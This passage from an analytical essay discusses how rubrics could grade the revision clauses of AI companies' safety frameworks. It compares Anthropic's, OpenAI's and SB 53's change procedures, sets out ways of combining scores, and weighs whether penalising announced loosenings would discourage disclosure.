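The latest edition covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, more than three months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, which reviewers called a "moving goalpost". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose to the highest of any company. Meta's grade also rose, and Google DeepMind's was the only one of the four to fall.

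This may be a fair result. Anthropic's new policy added regular Risk Reports, and the institute praises its commitments to third-party audits. The reviewers could weigh the four indicators as they liked, so they may have decided that these gains outweighed the lost promise. But the institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the retreat lowered Anthropic's grade, if at all.

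Even a severe penalty would have made little difference to the overall score, which is the average of six areas. Lowering Anthropic's framework grade by a full letter would have reduced its overall score from 2.66 to about 2.49, which is still a C+.

### Comparisons without grades

METR compares the companies' language on updating and lists successive versions of their policies, but gives no scores. Zhu's *Silent Revision* records the direction of each change but doesn't grade the clauses that allowed the changes. Readers can learn from Zhu that a company has loosened its framework and from SaferAI how strong the text is now, but they have to combine the two themselves.

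### What could a rubric mark?

A rubric that gives a mark for having a revision clause would not distinguish among the twelve companies with published frameworks, because all twelve have some language about updating. A company would earn the mark with the words "living document". Two graders would almost never disagree about the mark, and it would separate companies with a framework from those without one. Six companies that made the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment.

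Scoring the procedure is more informative. Graders would check who may change the framework, on what grounds and with what notice, using something like the seven conditions drawn from pollution law, drug trials and the US Constitution. They could do this before any revision happens, while the company can still fix the clause. They could also compare a newcomer with Anthropic, which has published nine versions. But a procedure is only a promise, and a company could do less than its clause requires, even though Anthropic has often done more.

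A grader could look instead at what a company has changed in the past, which is harder to fake. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded them in cyber tests, and in August it published a final framework without them, as Stelling and colleagues note. xAI might answer that the draft covered only future models. Still, someone grading only the August text would see that it lacked such thresholds but not that a model had just passed the old ones.

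Past changes are hard to score because companies have very different amounts of history. A developer that has published only one version has no record of loosening its framework because it has never revised it. A rubric that counted how often each company loosened its framework would put Anthropic near the bottom, partly because it has revised most often and keeps its old versions online.

The last option is to ignore history and grade the current text, as SaferAI does. Graders then assess what the company promises today and needn't guess at anyone's motives. A serious loosening should still lower the mark, as it did for xAI. If the method stays fixed, repeated assessments also build up a history, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues keep theirs unchanged. But a grader who looks only at the safeguards gives the same mark to a promise that managers can delete at any time and to one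 that can't be changed without an outsider's consent.

A good rubric would score a company's current safeguards and its revision procedure separately. Past changes are most useful for checking whether the company follows that procedure.

### Grading three clauses on the seven conditions

The grades below are illustrative and do not come from a rating organisation. A text gets 0 if it does nothing to meet a condition, 1 if it partly meets it or leaves the company as sole judge, and 2 if it fully meets it. The three texts are the change clause in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the minimum that California's SB 53 requires, and the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor.

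| Condition | Anthropic's change clause | SB 53's minimum | OpenAI's adjustment clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the direction | 0: the changelog need only list differences | 0: same rule for every change | 2: OpenAI must admit to an adjustment that can only lower safeguards |
| Spare current models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Redline in advance | 1: new text by the day it takes effect | 0: up to 30 days afterwards | 0: no advance notice |
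| New evidence about risk | 0: no reason required | 1: a justification, but any reason will do | 1: a rival's release is a new fact |
| Independent refusal | 1: the board must approve | 0 | 0: OpenAI's leadership decides |
| No rise in overall risk | 0 | 0 | 1: required, but OpenAI is the judge |
| Old commitment stands if a review is late | 1: no review date, but the text stays in force | 2: the developer must comply with its published framework | 2: requirements stay until OpenAI confirms what the rival did |
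| Total out of 14 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Some of these grades are debatable. OpenAI gets 2 for labelling because using the clause requires a public admission, even though OpenAI introduced the clause itself as a clarification. Anthropic gets 1 for independent refusal because its managers need the board's vote and the Trust appoints some of the directors. A stricter grader would give 0, since the Trust itself can only comment.

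Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best practice on each criterion. Across all 65 criteria the ceiling is 51 per cent, almost three times the median. A clause that combined the best of these three texts would score 8 out of 14. The other six marks would need rules that none of the three contains, such as one that exempts current models from a revision.

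### Averages, products and pass marks

The ranking depends on how a grader combines the seven numbers.

| Method | Anthropic | SB 53 | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | OpenAI first, the others level |
| Multiply the grades | 0 | 0 | 0 | all level |
| Add one to each grade, then multiply | 8 | 6 | 36 | OpenAI, Anthropic, SB 53 |
| Pass mark of 1 on independent refusal | pass | fail | fail | only Anthropic passes |

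An average lets a high grade on one condition make up for a low grade on another. OpenAI comes first even though no outsider can stop it from using its clause. Multiplying the grades prevents this, because a single zero makes the whole score zero, but each text here has at least three zeros, so they would all score zero. Adding one to each grade before multiplying still penalizes zeros, though less severely, and separates Anthropic from SB 53, whose marks are concentrated in fewer conditions.

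A pass mark reflects the idea that nothing can make up for the absence of certain conditions. But it makes the result depend on one grade. If the stricter grader is right about Anthropic's board, all three texts fail, and Anthropic's average also drops below SB 53's.

For graders who want a single number, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* includes a formula that multiplies weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. The aim is sensible, because a framework that fails on effectiveness shouldn't get a good total through paperwork. But the weights don't affect the ranking. Suppose one framework scores 4, 2 and 2 and another scores 2, 4 and 2. Both products are 16, and doubling the weight on effectiveness makes both 32. To make effectiveness count for more, the grader has to raise its score to a power. Squaring it gives 64 and 32.

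It is better to multiply the mark for safeguards by the mark for procedure than to average them, because a promise protects people only if it is still in force when a model reaches the threshold. Suppose Tarn's safeguards are worth 80 points but have a 30 per cent chance of surviving until then, while a rival's are worth 40 and have a 65 per cent chance. Tarn has the higher average, 55 to 52.5, but the rival has the higher product, 26 to 24, and the product is the better guide to how much protection people can expect. Nobody can measure those chances precisely, but even with rough grades, a weak procedure should reduce the value of a strong text instead of merely failing to add to it.

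OpenAI's 6 is also too generous as a score for the company, because OpenAI can bypass the adjustment clause and lower its requirements through its ordinary change process, which doesn't need the board's approval. That process scores about 1 out of 14 on the same scale, for leaving the old text in force until someone changes it. Managers could use it to remove the adjustment clause's conditions if they found them inconvenient. A rubric should therefore grade the easiest route by which a company can lower its requirements. On that basis Anthropic gets 3 and OpenAI gets 1, which reverses the order from the average.

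### Disagreement about direction

To score past changes, graders must decide whether each one loosened the policy, and careful readers disagree about this. In a LessWrong discussion of version 2.0, titled *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one complaint was that Anthropic had replaced evaluations set in advance with ones its employees would design as they went along. A reader replied that the old policy had neither specified any evaluation in full detail nor suggested that Anthropic would design them before training began. If so, Anthropic had given up much less than the complaint implied.

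Graders can score the same text differently. OpenAI's framework was the same in July and December 2025, but SaferAI's score for its governance fell from 38 to 35 per cent. The mark for external auditors fell from 75 to 50, while the mark for a culture in which staff can speak up rose from 1 to 25. Stelling and colleagues rechecked every company's marks for consistency whenever one company updated its framework, which may account for some of these changes. A three-point fall after a revision is therefore weak evidence that the revision loosened the framework.

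Alaga and colleagues suggest a Delphi study, which could help. Experts grade separately, read each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then grade again. This takes a lot of organising, and participants may adopt the best-known expert's view instead of following the best argument. For revisions, an easier first step is to have two graders compare the old and new texts on the same few cases, so that they argue about specific results.

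Some disputes will remain, especially over mixed changes, so a rubric should publish each company's tally with and without them.

### Clauses written for the graders

Once graders grade procedures, companies will write procedures that score well. Alaga and colleagues partly hope for this, since one purpose of public grades is to make companies compete for better ones. They also warn of "safety washing", in which a company makes its framework sound better than it is.

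On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier. They suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or that companies further behind may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and got 90 per cent for its commitment to yearly external audits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. That help may well have produced a better framework, but it also means the high score is not much evidence about what the company does when an audit goes badly.

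The best defence is to give full marks only for procedures that are hard to fake. Any company can write "we value external input on changes", but a company that lets an independent reviewer refuse its changes gives up real control, even if it does so for the score. Graders should also lower the procedure mark when a company fails to follow its own clause. Auditors could check this because they would see drafts and test results that the public cannot, and could tell whether a model was near the threshold when managers proposed the change. However, audits work only if the company cooperates.

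### Would marks for past changes punish candour?

Suppose a rubric takes off one mark for each loosened commitment that graders know about. Tarn loosens four commitments and announces all of them. A rival also loosens four but announces only one, and graders never find the other three. Tarn loses four marks and its rival loses one, which gives Tarn a reason to disclose less next year.

Williams and Freund prefer honesty to promises that a company won't keep, which is another reason for caution. A rubric that penalised every deletion would favour a company that left an empty promise in its framework over one that admitted the promise was empty and deleted it.

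A rubric could deduct more marks for hidden changes than for announced ones. If an announced loosening loses one mark and graders find a hidden one a quarter of the time, the penalty for a hidden one must exceed four marks before companies do better on average by announcing. That is a steep penalty, and it would sometimes fall on a company that had only been careless with its changelog. If graders found half of the hidden changes, any penalty above two marks would be enough. Graders could catch most silent edits for very little money by saving a copy of every framework each week.

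A simpler rubric would take nothing off the procedure mark for a loosening that the company announced, explained and timed properly, but would lower the safeguards mark because the new text requires less. Anthropic would then get credit for explaining version 3.0 at length, which Stelling and colleagues hold up as an example of openness, and lose marks for the promise it dropped. Keeping the two marks separate matters because Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures. A company that copied only the explanation should not regain its safeguards marks.

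A separate mark for procedure might also have prevented some of the anger over version 3.0, since readers could easily miss that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. Graders could have warned them in 2023, when the promise to pause was new, by giving the change clause a low mark.
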